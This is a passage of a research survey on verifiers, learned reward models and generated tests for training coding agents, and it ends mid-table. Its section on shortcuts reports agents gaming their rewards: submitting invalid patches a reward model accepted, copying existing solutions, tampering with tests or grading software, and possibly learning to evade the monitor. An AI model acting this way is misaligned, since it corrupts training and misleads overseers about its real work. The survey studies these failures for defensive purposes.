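This verifier would choose the right patch, and filtering out patches that score 0.8 or lower would leave only a correct one. But using the same scores as rewards would discourage attempt B, which is correct, and encourage attempt C, which is wrong.

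When all four attempts fail, tests give each a score of 0 and the model learns nothing from the issue. A learned verifier can still score the closest attempts higher. But dividing by the standard deviation of the scores to compute advantages magnifies tiny differences. Scores of 0.04, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02 produce advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if two attempts had passed the tests and two had failed.

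Reinforcement learning also makes a verifier's mistakes more common. Suppose the verifier overrates a kind of wrong patch that appears in one attempt in a hundred. If the verifier were used only to filter attempts, a few of these patches would get through, but if it were used as the reward, training would encourage the model to write more of them, until they might make up most of its attempts.

Sun and colleagues saw this happen with SWE-World, which predicts test results instead of running the tests. They trained an agent with a version of its reward model that gives a verdict without first reasoning in writing. After about 20 training steps, the agent's attempts became much shorter, because it had learned to submit invalid patches that the reward model accepted. With the version that reasons first, training stayed stable and the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 52.0% to 55.0%.

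### Two verifiers that chose equally well

Shum and colleagues found that how well a verifier chooses patches doesn't predict how well it works as a reward. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent with each of two early versions of SWE-RM that were about equally good at choosing patches. The agent improved steadily with one version, but with the other, training became unstable and eventually collapsed.

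| | Steady training | Collapsed training |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from choosing among patches | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
| Trajectories used to train the verifier | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Successful to failed trajectories | 2 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Models that produced them | Alibaba's models and Claude | Claude only |
| Collections of issues | Several | One |

The first verifier also had the higher AUC, and its calibration error was about a third as large. Shum and colleagues explain why this matters by comparing the ideal training update with the one that the verifier produces:

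Ideal update = average of c × g

Verifier's update = average of r × g

For each attempt, g is the change to the model that would make that attempt more likely, c is 1 if the attempt is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and r is the verifier's score. Only the highest r matters when choosing a patch, but every r affects the training update. Whenever a wrong attempt scores higher than a correct one, the update favors the wrong one. AUC measures how often correct attempts score higher than wrong ones.

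A perfectly calibrated verifier doesn't always produce the ideal update on average, although they also argue that it does. If half of all attempts are correct, a verifier that gives every attempt 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, yet the model can't learn anything from it. Poor calibration can also be harmless. Adding 0.2 to every score in a group may greatly increase the calibration error, but it leaves the advantages unchanged.

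The scores most need to separate correct from wrong attempts at the same issue, which the pooled AUC hardly measures. Shum and colleagues offer more direct evidence by plotting the scores of 32 attempts at each of eight randomly chosen issues. The first verifier mostly gave correct attempts high scores and wrong attempts low ones, while the second verifier's scores for correct and wrong attempts overlapped. Eight issues are a small sample. The verifiers' training data also differed in three ways, so it isn't clear which difference caused the collapse.

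### Adding a learned score to the tests

Shum and colleagues then used the finished SWE-RM to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, which made 16 attempts at each issue. Their combined reward uses both the tests and SWE-RM's score s, which lies between 0 and 1:

- 1 + s if the patch passes the fail-to-pass tests
- s if the agent finishes but the patch fails
- −0.5 + s if the agent doesn't finish

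A passing patch earns between 1 and 2, and a failing one earns at most 1, so the score can't rank a failing patch above a passing one. The score can help when an overly strict test rejects all 16 attempts, because the better ones still earn more, but it can't correct a weak test that accepts a wrong patch.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal-Bench |
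|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 54.8% | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Tests only | 51.8% | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| SWE-RM only | – | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| A poorly calibrated verifier only | – | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a score near 55% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Two models are somewhat easier to compare when tested on the same tasks. If their results differ on a fifth of the tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2 points, so a gap of less than about 4 points could easily be due to chance.

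The combined reward's 3-point lead over tests alone is therefore suggestive but not conclusive. It also led by 1.5 to 2.5 points on the other four benchmarks, so a lucky set of tasks is a less likely explanation. But there appears to have been only one training run per reward, so a lucky run is still possible. Training with the poorly calibrated verifier led to scores 8 to 15 points below those from tests alone, a gap much too large to be chance.

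When trained with SWE-RM's score alone, the agent improved faster at first than with tests alone, but made less progress later. Shum and colleagues attribute the slowdown to errors in the score. On the four other benchmarks, the results were within 1.3 points of those with tests alone. A learned score can therefore replace test results with little apparent loss in performance. But in these experiments, the repositories built successfully and the agent could run code in them.

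### Choosing trajectories to imitate

Zeng and colleagues trained a model without building any of the repositories. They collected 16,000 trajectories from an agent working on a plain Linux system without the projects' dependencies. Their verifier, Dockerless, searches the repository and compares each patch with the reference patch. It scored every trajectory twice, and they trained Qwen3.5-9B on the 4,000 with the highest average scores. They then compared this model with models trained on other sets.

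| Trajectories used for training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 41.3% | 32.3% |
| All 16,000 | 58.8% | 41.3% | 31.9% |
| 4,000 chosen at random | 58.2% | 44.3% | 32.0% |
| 4,000 from working environments, filtered by tests | 60.0% | 48.3% | 33.9% |
| 4,000 chosen by Dockerless | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |

On SWE-bench Verified alone, none of these differences is clearly more than chance. The three benchmarks together have 1,531 tasks, which reduces the standard error of a difference to about 1.1 points. Across all three, the Dockerless set led the random set by 3.0 points and the full pool by 3.5, so the selection probably helped. Its 0.7-point lead over the test-filtered set could easily be due to chance.

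That last comparison changes more than the filter, because the test-filtered trajectories also came from agents that could run the projects' code. Running the code seemed to help in Rust and C, where the model trained on these trajectories scored 7.0 and 13.3 points higher. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agents learned from compiler errors. But each gap probably amounts to only a few tasks, because SWE-bench Multilingual's 300 tasks cover many languages.

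Across the three benchmarks, models trained on the Dockerless set outscored those trained on the test-filtered set by 0.7 points. The lead grew to 2.5 points when the models had to work without the projects' dependencies. A model intended for repositories that won't build may therefore learn more from examples recorded under the same conditions.

Filtering isn't always worth the lost data. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) tested it on longer tasks, in which an agent writes a whole repository from a specification. A second agent inspected and scored each result. Training on 9,139 high-scoring trajectories raised a model's success rate from 11.4% to 23.5%, while training on the same number chosen at random raised it to 21.6%. But training for longer on all 19,050 trajectories raised it to 24.8%.

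The full pool helped here but not in Zeng and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the Qwen model started from a much lower score and could learn even from flawed examples. The Qwen Team had also used simple rules to remove broken trajectories beforehand.

A filter has different requirements from a reward. It can reject many good trajectories from a large pool as long as it keeps few bad ones, but when the pool is small it also has to keep enough examples to train on. The Qwen Team add that a reward has to spread its scores out, because a verifier that gives every attempt a similarly low score provides almost nothing to learn from.

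### Rewarding attempts without running tests

Xu and colleagues improved an agent using only rewards from R4P, the verifier that compares four patches at a time, but they did not repeat the training with real tests for comparison. Zeng and colleagues did compare verifier rewards with real tests. They started from the model trained on the Dockerless set and ran 50 steps of reinforcement learning with each of three rewards. One was the DeepSWE Verifier, which reads the agent's work without searching the repository.

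| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| DeepSWE Verifier | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
| Dockerless | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Real tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

The gap between Dockerless and real tests is two issues on SWE-bench Verified and 0.6 points across the three benchmarks. Both differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

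This doesn't establish that Dockerless is as good a reward as real tests, because the real tests improved the model by only 1.5 points overall. With a gain that small, a mediocre substitute can look almost as good. Fifty steps may also be too few for training to expose the verifier's weaknesses. A longer run with a larger gain from real tests would be a better comparison.

Scoring time isn't a major obstacle. An attempt took 2,308 seconds on average, and scoring it took 41 to 180 seconds depending on the reward. Dockerless was the slowest, but its scoring took only 7.2% of the total time. It also avoids building an environment for each repository, although it needs hardware to run the verifier.

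Dockerless still needs tests. Zeng and colleagues trained it on test results for 3,700 issues, and the issues used to train the agent came from SWE-rebench V2, where every task has tests. How well the method works on projects that never had adequate tests remains unknown.

### Generated tests as graders

Generated tests can also supply training tasks when developers haven't written tests. Jain and colleagues built R2E-Gym from commits, many of which have no matching issue. They used the developers' tests where a commit had them and generated tests where it didn't. A model then wrote an issue for each commit, using the failing tests as a guide. Because the issue was written after the tests, it could mention details that the tests required.

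They trained one model on 400 trajectories from these synthetic tasks and another on 400 from tasks with real issues. The first solved 27.8% of SWE-bench Verified and the second 28.0%, a difference of one issue. But many of the synthetic tasks may have used human-written tests, so the result is better evidence for generated issues than for generated tests. Both models also learned only by imitation, so the experiment doesn't show whether generated tests would work as a reward.

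In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) used generated tests as the only reward in reinforcement learning. For each task, an agent removes a working feature from an existing project and describes what it should do. The model being trained has to write the feature again. The agent creates the tests by running the original code on various inputs and recording the results. The tests don't check details that the description leaves open, such as the wording of an error message.

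Ye and colleagues then check the tests in three stages:

- The tests must fail in two runs without the feature and pass in four runs with the original code.
- A coding agent attempts each task four times, and a reviewing agent looks for correct solutions that the tests rejected and wrong ones that they accepted. Tasks with faulty tests are dropped.
- A strong model attempts each task several times, and only tasks with both successes and failures remain.

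They also removed tasks in which an agent could recover the deleted code from leftover files. They trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 model on the remaining 5,545 tasks, and compared this full set with smaller samples and with about 8,000 tasks that had not gone through the checks.

| Training tasks | DeepSWE tasks solved | New CodeMidas tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 35.0% |
| 1,000 checked | 17.6% | 41.3% |
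| 3,000 checked | 19.1% | 43.2% |
| 5,545 checked | 21.7% | 44.7% |
| About 8,000 unchecked | 17.1% | 40.2% |

Training on 1,000 checked tasks worked at least as well as training on 8,000 unchecked ones. On SWE-bench Pro, however, training on the full checked set scored only 0.6 points higher than training on the unchecked set. The unchecked tasks could also contain traces of the solution, so better tests may explain only part of the difference.

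These results show that a model can learn a great deal from generated tests alone. Ye and colleagues did not compare generated tests with human-written ones, so we can't conclude that they are equally good. Their tests also have an advantage over tests that a model writes for a live issue, because the original code supplies the correct results and the model doesn't have to infer them from a bug report. Training tasks made from merged fixes have the same advantage, but only if the repository builds.

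Rewarding a model for writing tests could also reward tests that break the grading software, because the failure can look like the rejection of a wrong patch. To prevent this, Tao and colleagues, who trained separate agents to write tests and repair code, exclude an attempt from training if any of its runs fails for technical reasons.

### When agents exploit human-written tests

Human-written tests are an imperfect reward too. The Qwen Team use an agent to find training tasks whose tests don't match the instructions. The agent explores the repository, reads the tests, and judges whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests check the requested behavior.

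The agent recognized mismatches best when it had the reference patch and some examples. Measured against human labels, it recognized 87% of the tasks whose tests matched the instructions, but 24% of the tasks it labeled as matching did not match. Filtering with this agent improved reinforcement learning results on SWE-bench Multilingual and Pro but made little difference on Verified.

Agents can still take shortcuts on the tasks that remain after bad ones are removed. The Qwen Team reviewed attempts by their Qwen-Turbo model and found that in 4.3% of them, the agent had retrieved an existing solution instead of working one out. Those attempts passed the tests 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts, so reinforcement learning tends to encourage this shortcut. Attempts that interfered with the tests or the grading software passed less often than average, probably because the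 team had secured the environment against some of these methods.

They then added a monitor that checks the agent's commands, network use and file access during training, and reduces the reward when it detects suspicious behavior. The table gives average results on SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro for models trained with and without the monitor.

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
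|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed using a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The model trained without the monitor scored 7.7 points higher on the tests, but it relied on shortcuts for about two-fifths of its successes, and an open issue has no existing solution to retrieve.

The 0.6% is probably an underestimate. The same monitor sets the penalties and counts the shortcuts, so any shortcuts it misses are counted as real successes. The model may also have learned to avoid behavior the monitor detects while finding shortcuts it misses.

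A verifier that checks only the patch wouldn't solve this problem, because a copied fix can be correct. Detecting the copying requires looking at how the agent produced the patch.

### Renewing the verifier as the agent improves

The Qwen Team argues that no fixed verifier can guide training indefinitely. Any test or learned score captures only part of what people want from a fix. As an agent improves, it gets better at finding patches that earn a high score without meeting the other requirements. The team therefore updates its monitor after each stage of training. A reviewing agent examines new attempts, and the team adds recurring shortcuts to the monitor's list.

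Their results support using a monitor more clearly than they support updating it. Late in the run without a monitor, the share of honest successes fell sharply while the test pass rate could still rise. But the team compared an updated monitor only with no monitor. A comparison with a monitor that stays unchanged during training would show how much the updates contribute.

Verifiers also seem to become outdated for choosing patches when agents improve, as DeepSWE's tests and learned score did with a much stronger agent. A verifier trained on an older agent's obvious mistakes may miss a newer agent's subtler ones.

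Updating a learned verifier requires new attempts by the current agent and reliable labels for them. In the published experiments, those labels come mostly from tests. Developers can use a learned verifier to train an agent on many repositories without running their tests, but they still need some repositories with good tests. They can use those tests to label attempts for the next version of the verifier and to detect when the agent's rewards are rising but its patches are no longer improving.

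## Do tests and code from the same model share the same mistakes?

Tests and code from the same model often share the same mistakes. In the clearest experiment, tests that models wrote after producing faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written from the task description alone. A model's tests can also repeat the code's mistakes when it writes them without seeing the code. Nobody appears to have measured how much having a different model write the tests helps on repository issues.

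### One misreading, two places

One issue reported that SymPy, a mathematics library, left out the brackets around a denominator of the form 1/X when printing a formula as text, which changed the formula's value. The reference patch corrects the check that decides when to print brackets. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) describes a wrong fix that instead simplifies the formula before printing it, which removes the denominator, and a generated test that expects exactly this simplified formula. The test fails on both the buggy code and the reference patch, but passes with the wrong fix.

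An agent that wrote both would see its test pass and conclude that it had fixed the bug. This is a shared error, a mistake that the writer of the code and the verifier both make, so the check doesn't reveal it. Shared errors can arise in three ways:

- The test writer has seen the faulty code and takes its behavior to be correct.
- The same model misreads the issue twice, once for the code and once for the test.
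- Different models make the same mistake because they learned from similar code and text.

Writing the test in a fresh conversation keeps the model from copying the code's behavior into the test, but the model may still misread the issue the same way again. A different model may read the issue correctly, unless its training leads it to the same misreading.

Suppose an agent writes 100 patches and 40 are wrong. If a test's mistakes are unrelated to the patches' mistakes and it misses a quarter of the wrong patches, it accepts 10 of them. Now suppose half of the wrong patches are based on a misreading that the test is also based on. The test accepts all 20 of those and a quarter of the other 20, for a total of 25 wrong patches. The next table shows what happens when each patch has to pass more tests of the same kind.

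| Tests each patch must pass | Wrong patches accepted, nothing shared | Wrong patches accepted, half share the test's misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 25 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 21.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 20.3 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 20 |

Extra tests remove the ordinary mistakes but leave the 20 patches that share the misreading.

Half is probably too high an estimate for shared mistakes. In *SWE-Compass*, misread requirements accounted for 30% to 34% of an agent's failures, depending on the model. If a third of the 40 wrong patches rested on a misreading and the test repeated every one, about 20 would pass instead of 25. A test writer won't repeat every misreading, which would lower the number further, but it could share other mistakes, such as a forgotten edge case.

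### After seeing the code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured what happens when a model writes tests for its own faulty code. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. Each model wrote ten solutions to every task in three collections of short Python exercises. The researchers kept only programs that ran without crashing, gave a wrong result on at least one of the collection's own tests, and failed no more than half of them. If several programs remained for a task, they used the one that failed the fewest tests. This selection made the faults harder to find than average, which partly explains the low detection rates.

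In one condition, the model wrote tests in a fresh conversation that contained only the task description. In the other, the conversation already included the request for code and the faulty program as the model's answer. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution. The tests detected about 25% of the faults in the fresh conversations and 14% in the others. All five models had lower detection rates when the conversation included the faulty program, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

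Once a model had the code, the description seemed to make little difference. Adding the code to the description lowered detection by 13.2 points on average, and then removing the description lowered it by only another 1.9. In the one collection where deliberately vague descriptions were tested, even these worked better alone than the full description did with the code. A vague issue is therefore not a good reason to show the test writer the patch.

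Fault detection was still 13 to 16 points lower with the code in view than with the description alone, even when the models reasoned step by step, summarized the code first, or questioned and corrected their tests afterwards. Self-questioning nearly doubled the number of tests that Claude Haiku wrote, but those tests still found fewer faults.

The most likely weak point is the test oracle. Tests written before the code and tests written after it both ran more than 95% of the program's lines. The tests written from the description alone often triggered the faulty behavior less frequently than the others, yet they detected it more often. A model that has seen the code apparently often picks a revealing input and then records the wrong output as correct. Konstantinou and colleagues did not examine the assertions directly, but *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026),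 another study of model-written Python functions, supports this explanation. Models received inputs known to trigger the faults and an explicit description of the intended behavior, but their tests still detected at most about 30% of the faults.

The difference between 25% and 14% isolates the effect of seeing the code. It doesn't measure the effect of misreading a task twice, because the same model wrote the program in both conditions. The description-based tests may have missed some of the other 75% of faults because the model repeated a misreading, and others because of poor inputs or faulty arithmetic. The programs were also short and self-contained. On a repository issue, the test writer can't work from the description alone, because it has to read the old code to know how to call it.

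Some evidence comes from repositories. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models write tests for 41 real bugs, 31 of them from SWE-bench. The tests detected 7.1% of the bugs when the models were given the buggy code and 13.5% when they were given the developers' fixed version. However, the models didn't receive a description of the bug. A model writing a reproduction test starts from an issue, which is evidence that the old code is wrong.

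Huang and colleagues also found that models are misled less by their own faulty code than by faulty code from elsewhere. On simple exercises, they measured the share of generated tests that passed on a correct program. Replacing the correct code in the prompt with faulty code lowered this share by 8.5 percentage points if the model had written the faulty code, and by 17.1 if it came from elsewhere. This is evidence against the idea that models especially trust their own code. But the code from elsewhere may have had more serious faults, because they picked it at random from the output of all their models, including weak ones. They also found that tests improved as the faulty code became more similar to the correct version.

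### Misreading an issue twice

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* has the most relevant figures from repositories. OpenHands, using GPT-5-mini, wrote a fix and a reproduction test in a single attempt at each of 433 issues from SWE-bench Verified. About 38% of the fixes were wrong, and about 28% of the tests broke the fail-then-pass rule. Both failed on 86 issues (19.9%), compared with the 46 (10.6%) expected if the failures were unrelated.

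*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* attributes the excess to a shared misreading, but differences in difficulty could also produce it. Suppose half the issues are so easy that the fix and the test are always right, while on the other half the fix is wrong 77% of the time and the test 55% of the time, independently. The overall failure rates would match the real ones, and the fix and test would both fail on about 21% of issues without any shared misreading. This is an extreme case, and LogicStar found no significant correlation between how hard a bug is to reproduce and how hard it is to fix. Still, the comparison with 10.6% doesn't show why the fix and the test fail together. The agent also wrote both in one attempt, so the comparison can't distinguish a repeated misreading from the effect of seeing the code.

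The other 80 wrong fixes came with a valid reproduction test, but that test passed with both the reference patch and the wrong fix. Even when one agent writes both the fix and the test, about half of its wrong fixes pass because the test is too weak, rather than incorrect.

A direct comparison would have two models write patches and tests for the same issues, then run both models' tests on both models' patches. If model A's tests were only weak, they would accept too many wrong patches from both models. If they shared A's misreadings of the issues, they would accept a larger share of A's wrong patches than of B's, and B's tests would show the opposite pattern. No published study of repository issues appears to have reported this comparison. Ahmed and colleagues found that many patches pass generated tests but fail withheld ones. They used the same model for the patch and the test in every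 case. They repeated the experiment with a second model but did not run either model's tests on the other's patches.

Tao and colleagues came closer to this comparison when they gave a Qwen repair agent tests from GPT-5.6-sol instead of from a trained Qwen model. The share of issues the agent solved rose by about one percentage point. But GPT-5.6-sol reproduces far more bugs, so its tests should help more even if using a different model has no benefit in itself. The SWEPATCHTEST collection, with patches from 23 models, would suit the missing comparison.

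### Different models with the same fault

Coding agents from different companies can fail on exactly the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people each independently wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Their programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would explain. In the new experiment, five agent systems using 23 models wrote 69 programs in three languages, and 48 passed an entry test of 200 cases.

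The researchers then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs. Of these programs, 27 made no mistakes. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were unrelated.

The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which is part of the specification. A program has to find the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. The two circles are the same for some triangles, so a faulty program can pass many tests before the mistake appears. Ron and colleagues did not have the agents write tests, but if an agent made this mistake in a test, the test's expected answer would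 be wrong and the faulty program would pass.

Using a different agent system helped only slightly. Two faulty programs from the same system failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs, compared with 55% for programs from different systems.

Taking a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that caused more than half of all the individual failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173.

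A larger study compares programs from the same model with programs from different ones. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance:

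Expected shared failures = F₁ × F₂ / T

F₁ and F₂ are the numbers of tests each program fails, and T is the total number of tests. If two programs each fail 4 of 10 tests, they would share 1.6 failures on average by chance. Sharing 3 would be 1.75 standard deviations above this. The average pair was 2.04 standard deviations above chance on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases. Pairs from different models overlapped less than pairs from the same model, but only by 0.36 on ordinary inputs and 0.78 on edge cases. Some of the overlap is unavoidable, because many programs fail a hard test, whichever model wrote them.

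Nogueira and colleagues also found that voting among five programs from one model achieved 24% of the improvement that would be possible if their failures were unrelated, compared with 44% for five programs from a mixture of models. Yet the single-model groups were correct more often, 94% of the time compared with 91%, probably because strong models supplied more of the programs in those groups, so a second model's quality can matter more than its independence.

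*Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) describes a "popularity trap," in which models frequently produce the same incorrect solution. Choosing the answer most models agree on can select that shared mistake. All three studies compare code with code, so their figures don't directly apply to tests used to judge patches.

### Tests that miss people's errors more often than models'

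Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, found that tests built mainly from model output missed faults in human-written contest programs much more often than faults in model-written ones. This suggests that shared errors are not the main weakness of generated tests, since shared errors would make the tests worst at finding models' mistakes. Models' errors clustered in a few patterns, while people's errors were more varied and included problems such as numbers too large for the integer format.

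The tests in this study came from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark in which models help generate the inputs but a correct reference program computes the expected outputs, so a model's misreading of a problem can't affect those outputs. The finding therefore suggests that models are fairly good at choosing inputs that expose typical model errors. It doesn't show that they would also predict the correct outputs, as they have to for a live issue.

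Ma and colleagues had three open models write 50 complete tests for each contest problem, then discarded the tests that disagreed with the reference program, which left very few. The remaining tests often detected fewer than 60% of the wrong programs that people had submitted, and they caught every wrong program on fewer than 10% of the problems. Models' own solutions also did substantially better on these tests than on the contest's official ones. Shared errors would produce this gap, but so would tests that are too easy.

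Ma and colleagues also give an approximate limit on what more tests can achieve when the tests resemble one another:

Highest detection rate ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ)

Here p is the average chance that one test detects a fault, and ρ is the average correlation between the tests' results. If each test detects a fault 20% of the time and the correlation is 0.1, an unlimited number of tests would detect about 89% of faults. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is about 36%. In the paper's experiments with randomly generated inputs, detection leveled off below 100%, as this formula predicts. Asking the same model for ten more tests may therefore detect very few additional faults, even when all the tests are correct.

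### Writing the test first

Writing the test before the fix prevents the test from copying the fix's behavior. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* tested this on 120 human-reported bugs at Google. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro made 20 attempts at each bug under three sets of instructions: write the test first, write the fix first, or write the two in any order.

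Among completed attempts in which the agent's test failed on the old code and passed with the agent's fix, the fix also passed the developers' test 53% of the time when the agent wrote the test first and 45% when it wrote the fix first. Across all attempts, only 17% to 18% of the fixes passed the developers' test. An agent's own test is therefore useful evidence even when the same model writes the fix in the same attempt, and the evidence seems somewhat stronger when the test comes first.

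When the fix was correct, tests written last were valid 54% of the time, compared with 33% for tests written first. Huang and colleagues likewise found that correct code in the prompt leads to better tests. But the agent doesn't know whether its fix is correct. When it could choose the order, it edited a test before any other file in only about a quarter of the attempts that changed files.

The order made little difference to how many bugs the agent could fix in 20 attempts. It mainly affected how strongly a passing test indicates that the fix is correct.

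### Using a second model

The evidence for having a different model write the test is still indirect. The voting results suggest that changing models removes some shared failures, but many remain. A weaker model may also write worse tests, and Tao and colleagues found that poor tests can lead an agent to break correct patches. Until someone swaps tests between models on the same issues and compares the results, a strong test writer is a safer choice than a weaker one from another company.

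Hiding the tests doesn't ensure independence either. Wu and colleagues distinguish between hiding a test from the agent and basing it on an independent reading of the issue. A hidden test prevents the agent from fitting its patch to the assertions, but if the same model wrote the test, it may rest on the misreading that produced the bad patch. They recommend that evaluations report whether the patch and the test came from shared models or prompts.

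### Hardening the test and the fix together

CoHarden, the system presented in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, writes the test first and then tries to make it stricter. In the first stage, the agent writes a reproduction test and may not edit the source code. The second stage has up to five rounds:

1. The agent writes or revises the fix and the test until the test fails on the old code and passes with the fix.
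2. A model writes up to 12 altered versions of the fix. Some hide the symptom, some fix only part of the bug, some work only for a particular input, and some substitute different behavior.
3. CoHarden runs these versions against the new test and the test from the previous round. If more than 20% pass the new test but fail the old one, the new test has become too lenient and the agent continues.

For example, if 3 of 12 versions pass only the new test, the share is 25% and another round follows. The agent uses the surviving altered versions to strengthen the test.

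With GPT-5-mini, CoHarden solved 69.4% of the 433 issues, compared with 61.4% when the same agent wrote the fix and test together in the ordinary way. This difference of about 35 issues is unlikely to be due to chance. Ordinary self-revision with the same number of rounds reached 63.8%, so extra computation explains only part of the gain. CoHarden also helped stronger models, adding 6.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 7.9 for Claude Opus 4.5.

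| Version | Issues solved | Valid reproduction tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full CoHarden | 69.4% | 78.9% |
| Without the test-first stage | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Without hardening | 61.0% | 82.6% |
| Without either | 61.4% | 72.7% |

Neither stage helped much on its own. Writing the test first produced the most valid tests but no additional correct fixes, apparently because many of the tests were too weak to reject a bad fix. Hardening alone added one point, perhaps because hardening a test based on a wrong reading only makes it enforce the same mistake more strictly.

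A separate experiment supports the first explanation. It compared how well OpenHands fixed bugs with and without tests from four generators, including OpenHands itself. The valid tests were split in half by how often they accepted altered fixes that the developers' tests rejected. The stricter half raised the success rate by 8.5 points, and the more lenient half had no effect. Tests that failed with the reference patch lowered the success rate by 3.6 points.

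Hardening therefore works well against weak tests, but it can't reliably correct a shared misreading. The same model writes the fix, the test and the altered versions, and the previous test is the only standard for judging the new one. In the SymPy example, the agent could keep refining a test that expects the simplified formula without discovering that the formula should not have been simplified. The gains nearly stop after the third round, and *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* suggests this may be because the test and the fix adapt to each other.

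Correcting such a mistake requires information from outside the model. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* likewise concludes that people still need to check the expected results in generated tests. Checking them can take much less work than reviewing the whole patch. For the SymPy issue, a maintainer could read only the line of the test that contains the expected formula.

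## Do language-model judges favour code of their own kind?

Language models seem to favour their own code, but only slightly once an experiment controls for the judge's ability. On short Python exercises, eleven judges chose a wrong program over a correct one about four percentage points more often, on average, when the wrong program was their own than when it was another model's. The wording of the request can change verdicts much more. Nearly all of this evidence concerns prompted judges, which are general models asked for a verdict without special training for the task.

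### A wrong answer from someone else

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from another model. A strong judge may often choose its own answers because they are better, so researchers tested for self-preference on tasks with checkable answers. They looked at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and another model's was correct, and counted it as bias if the judge still chose its own.

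But a judge that can't solve a problem may not recognize a correct solution either, and will then approve wrong answers whoever wrote them. The earlier studies used only problems the judge had got wrong, which are the ones it was least able to judge.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this with a swap. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem and asked for a new verdict:

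Self-preference = chance that the judge chooses its own wrong answer − chance that it chooses another model's wrong answer

The judge compares each wrong answer, its own and another model's, with the same correct answer. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, chose its own wrong programs with an average probability of 38% and other models' wrong programs with a probability of about 31%, so only 6.5 points of the 38% count as self-preference.

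They repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 16 models and nine datasets. Of the earlier results, 51% remained statistically significant. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original method measured.

The code tasks came from MBPP+, a collection of short Python exercises with tests. Before the correction, the eleven judges chose their own wrong program with an average probability of 33%. After the correction, their self-preference averaged 4.4 points and was statistically significant for seven of them, ranging from 1.0 point for Llama 3.1 8B to 10.3 for Qwen2.5 72B, which had looked like one of the least biased judges before the correction. Each figure is based on only 45 to 147 programs, and all eleven models date from 2024.

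Even those four points may come from shared errors, in which the judge repeats the misreading behind its program, rather than from a model recognizing its own style. Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only rival answers that matched the judge's wrong answer, and the results were similar but less precise. That check suits multiple-choice questions better than code, where it is harder to tell whether two wrong programs share a fault.

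*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures self-preference without needing known correct answers. Two strong models score every response, and each judge then chooses between its own response and another model's that scored within 0.25 points of it on a 10-point scale. The study subtracts a baseline that leaves out the judge's own responses. Across 20 models, more capable judges were not reliably fairer. Having judges compare responses on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The questions were general, including how to clean a showerhead, so the result may not hold for code.

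### Telling a judge that the code is its own

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) tested whether a claim about authorship alone can change a judge's verdict. They used 5,352 pairs of candidates, one correct and one wrong, from an existing benchmark. The tasks were writing code, repairing code and writing a test with the right expected output. The judge had to pick the better candidate, and a note in the prompt described the one shown first. One such note attributed that candidate to the judge's own model family. The code stayed the same. They ran each pair in both orders, so the note described the correct candidate half the time.

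Their accuracy figures for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B imply that it chose the candidate shown first this often:

| Note about the candidate shown first | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation |
|---|---|---|---|
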